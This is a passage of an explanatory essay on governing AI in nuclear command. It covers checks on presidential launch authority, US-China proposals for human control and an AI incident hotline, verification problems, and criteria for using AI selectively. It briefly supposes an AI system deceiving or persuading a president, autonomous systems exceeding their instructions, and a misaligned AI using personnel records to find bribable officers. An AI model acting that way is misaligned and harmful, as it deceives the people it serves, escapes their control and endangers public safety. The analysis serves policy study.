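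Most of these proposals respond to the fear of a reckless president, but they would also help if an AI system deceived or persuaded a sensible one. They would add little protection if the second official heard the same false briefing as the president, and much more if that official consulted the AI-free warning chain instead.

The second official also needs to be free to refuse. A president can dismiss a defence secretary but not a vice president or the speaker of the House.

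Opponents object that a second vote takes time and that the second official may be unreachable. An enemy could also prevent retaliation by killing either person. Robert Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, warned senators in 2017 that changes to the system could affect deterrence and allies' confidence in American protection. The constitutional objection is stronger here than against the AI bills, because this rule would actually limit the president's command.

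Betts and Waxman meet the objection about speed by applying their rule only to first strikes. This makes sense as a check on a reckless president but does not cover a false warning, where the president believes an attack has begun and the order is retaliation. The exception for retaliation would be much safer if it applied only after a nuclear weapon had exploded.

### What Washington and Beijing could agree

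In September 2026, Brookings, a US think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai gave an American and a Chinese view of how the two countries could go beyond the Lima sentence. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) described their proposals.

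Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the cyberattack. Jiang proposed similar red lines, under which AI should not independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and energy, finance and healthcare systems should also be protected.

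These rules would cover a danger that the Lima sentence leaves out, in which an AI system causes a real crisis without anyone deciding to use nuclear weapons. Lin gives an example that would need a further rule. An AI is allowed to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons, but the other side also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces. The AI is not part of nuclear command, but its attack could look like the start of a nuclear war.

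Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of automation. Agreeing on one would be difficult. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia has already objected to terms such as "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that human launch authority is meaningful only if cooperative agreements turn the principle into operational safeguards. Another article in that issue, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, takes up the same problem. Kimball had complained in July that the major nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on how each puts "human in the loop" into practice.

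**Crisis lines.** Jiang's most concrete proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI reacted to suspicious activity on its network, the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the line to explain that its AI had acted by accident or without authority, or to say that officials were still investigating.

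China and the United States already have a military crisis line, and its record is poor. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The officers on an AI hotline would therefore need standing permission to answer calls and to pass on a few kinds of message that both governments had approved in advance. Even if the rival doubted the message, it would have a reason to wait.

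Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China handles AI and nuclear weapons in the same Foreign Ministry department, while the United States divides AI among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others, which may make it harder for the two sides to find the right counterparts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, doubts that the old treaty-based approach can be rebuilt with three nuclear "peers". But it is fairly hopeful about AI in nuclear forces, where it thinks there may be more room for agreement than on other nuclear or AI issues.

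### The verification problem

Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that are large and slow to build. A missile silo takes months or years to build, and satellites can photograph the work. Lin explains that AI development happens indoors and that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without examining the code running on it. Even then, a determined government could disguise the code's purpose.

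An inspector who could read a warning system's code would also learn how to fool the system, so no nuclear power is likely to let a rival read it. Even if inspectors confirmed that a program had been removed, staff could restore it from a copy after the inspectors left, possibly within minutes, whereas a destroyed missile force takes years to rebuild.

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and that states should not rely on such agreements for protection. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another US think tank, is slightly more optimistic. It argues that any arms control for AI is likely to be challenging but may be possible in some cases under the right conditions.

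Lin is right about code, but human control also depends on people, rules and equipment, which outsiders can observe more easily. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. A September 2026 Arms Control Association editorial also called for independent audits. The table gives examples of what such reporting and observation might cover.

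| What a state could show | What others would learn | How the state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations listing the steps that require a person | What the state has promised | Lie, and risk exposure by a leak or a defector |
| Launch procedures, demonstrated on training equipment | Whether crews have to act | Hide an automatic bypass in the real equipment |
| Exercises in which organisers insert a false warning | Whether officers question the software | Tell the officers beforehand |
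| Staffing levels and training for each shift | Whether enough people are there to check the software | Assign people who only watch |

These measures could reveal gradual automation, such as a warning centre that cuts its staff from twenty to two because the software seems reliable. A government that automates gradually may not be trying to hide it, and questions from other countries could make it notice the change. The measures would not reveal a secret switch that put a system like Perimeter into automatic mode.

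States also have less reason to cheat on human control than on missile numbers. Extra missiles give a state an advantage over its rivals, but unreliable software for assessing attacks mainly endangers the state that uses it. Lin similarly thinks states are very unlikely to agree not to use AI to threaten each other's nuclear forces, for example by tracking submarines, but can reduce the risks from their own nuclear AI through self-restraint.

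### The case for using AI selectively

Lin is also the most careful advocate of using some AI in nuclear forces. He accepts that fears of escalation are well founded but thinks they cover only a small part of the subject. Computers already do much of the work in nuclear forces, and AI could do some of it better. A broad ban would give up those improvements and might leave people with worse tools for preventing an accident.

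Some of the uses he describes are mundane. AI could predict when a missile part will fail, so that technicians replace it just in time, or help planners find the best route for a cruise missile. Other uses would strengthen human control directly. AI could go through the records of people who work with nuclear weapons, looking for money problems, drug use or security violations, and flag concerns for a person to review. It could also recognise authorised staff by the way they walk, which would make it harder for an intruder to reach a weapon. (The screening software would need good protection, since its records would tell a spy or a misaligned AI which officers were easiest to bribe.)

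Christopher Ford, who oversaw arms control at the US State Department in Trump's first term, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) that AI decision support might help a president who has only minutes to decide. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI could leave more time for the decision by processing satellite and radar data faster. The American, British and French governments voted against the UN resolution partly because it left out such benefits.

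Lin offers six criteria for judging a use of AI. A use is less risky if mistakes have small consequences, if businesses are developing something similar, if people have time to review the output, if there is a clear right answer to check it against, if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if something independent can limit the damage when the AI fails. Lin does not combine the criteria into a score, but the more of them a use meets, the more sense the use makes. Here is how four uses compare.

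| Criterion | Predicting part failures | Choosing targets in peacetime | Filtering false missile tracks | Recommending a response in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small consequences | Yes | No | No | No |
| Similar commercial use | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Time for review | Yes | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| Clear right answer | Yes | Partly | Yes, for known launches | No |
| System works without it | Yes | Yes | If crews keep the raw data | If staff can still brief the president |
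| Damage can be limited | Yes | Yes, before any launch | If a separate sensor can check | Hardly |

Lin does not defend the uses that worry critics most. He writes that an AI that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 false alarm for a real attack. He also finds a human in the loop "hardly reassuring" if that person's only information is an automated system's recommendation.

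Kimball and Lin disagree mainly about targeting. Kimball would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans as well as from finding new ones during a war. Lin treats planning in advance as one of the safer uses of AI, because people can check the results before anyone acts on them. Lin has the better argument as long as planners do check the results. If they don't, an error could remain in the president's book of options for years, and a president in a crisis would have no time to find it.

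Critics doubt that governments would stick to a careful selection of uses for AI. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, expects states to be drawn to deeper integration of AI despite concerns about reliability and oversight. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that language models were still "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved considerably since then, but their advice in simulated crises was still unstable in the 2026 tests.

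The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants decision-makers to have tools for assessing the conclusions of AI systems that go into service. In NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller recommend that the United States first research low-risk approaches and fail-safe protocols, and publish the results where it safely can. They also recommend banning fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood.

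A narrow ban would preserve most of what Lin wants. It could bar AI from recommending a nuclear response during a crisis, and bar any single model from processing all the evidence of an attack. The military could still use AI to maintain missiles, screen staff and filter false tracks from one type of sensor. It would lose the help that Ford hopes AI could give a president with only minutes to decide, but giving up launch on warning would give that president more time than any software could.
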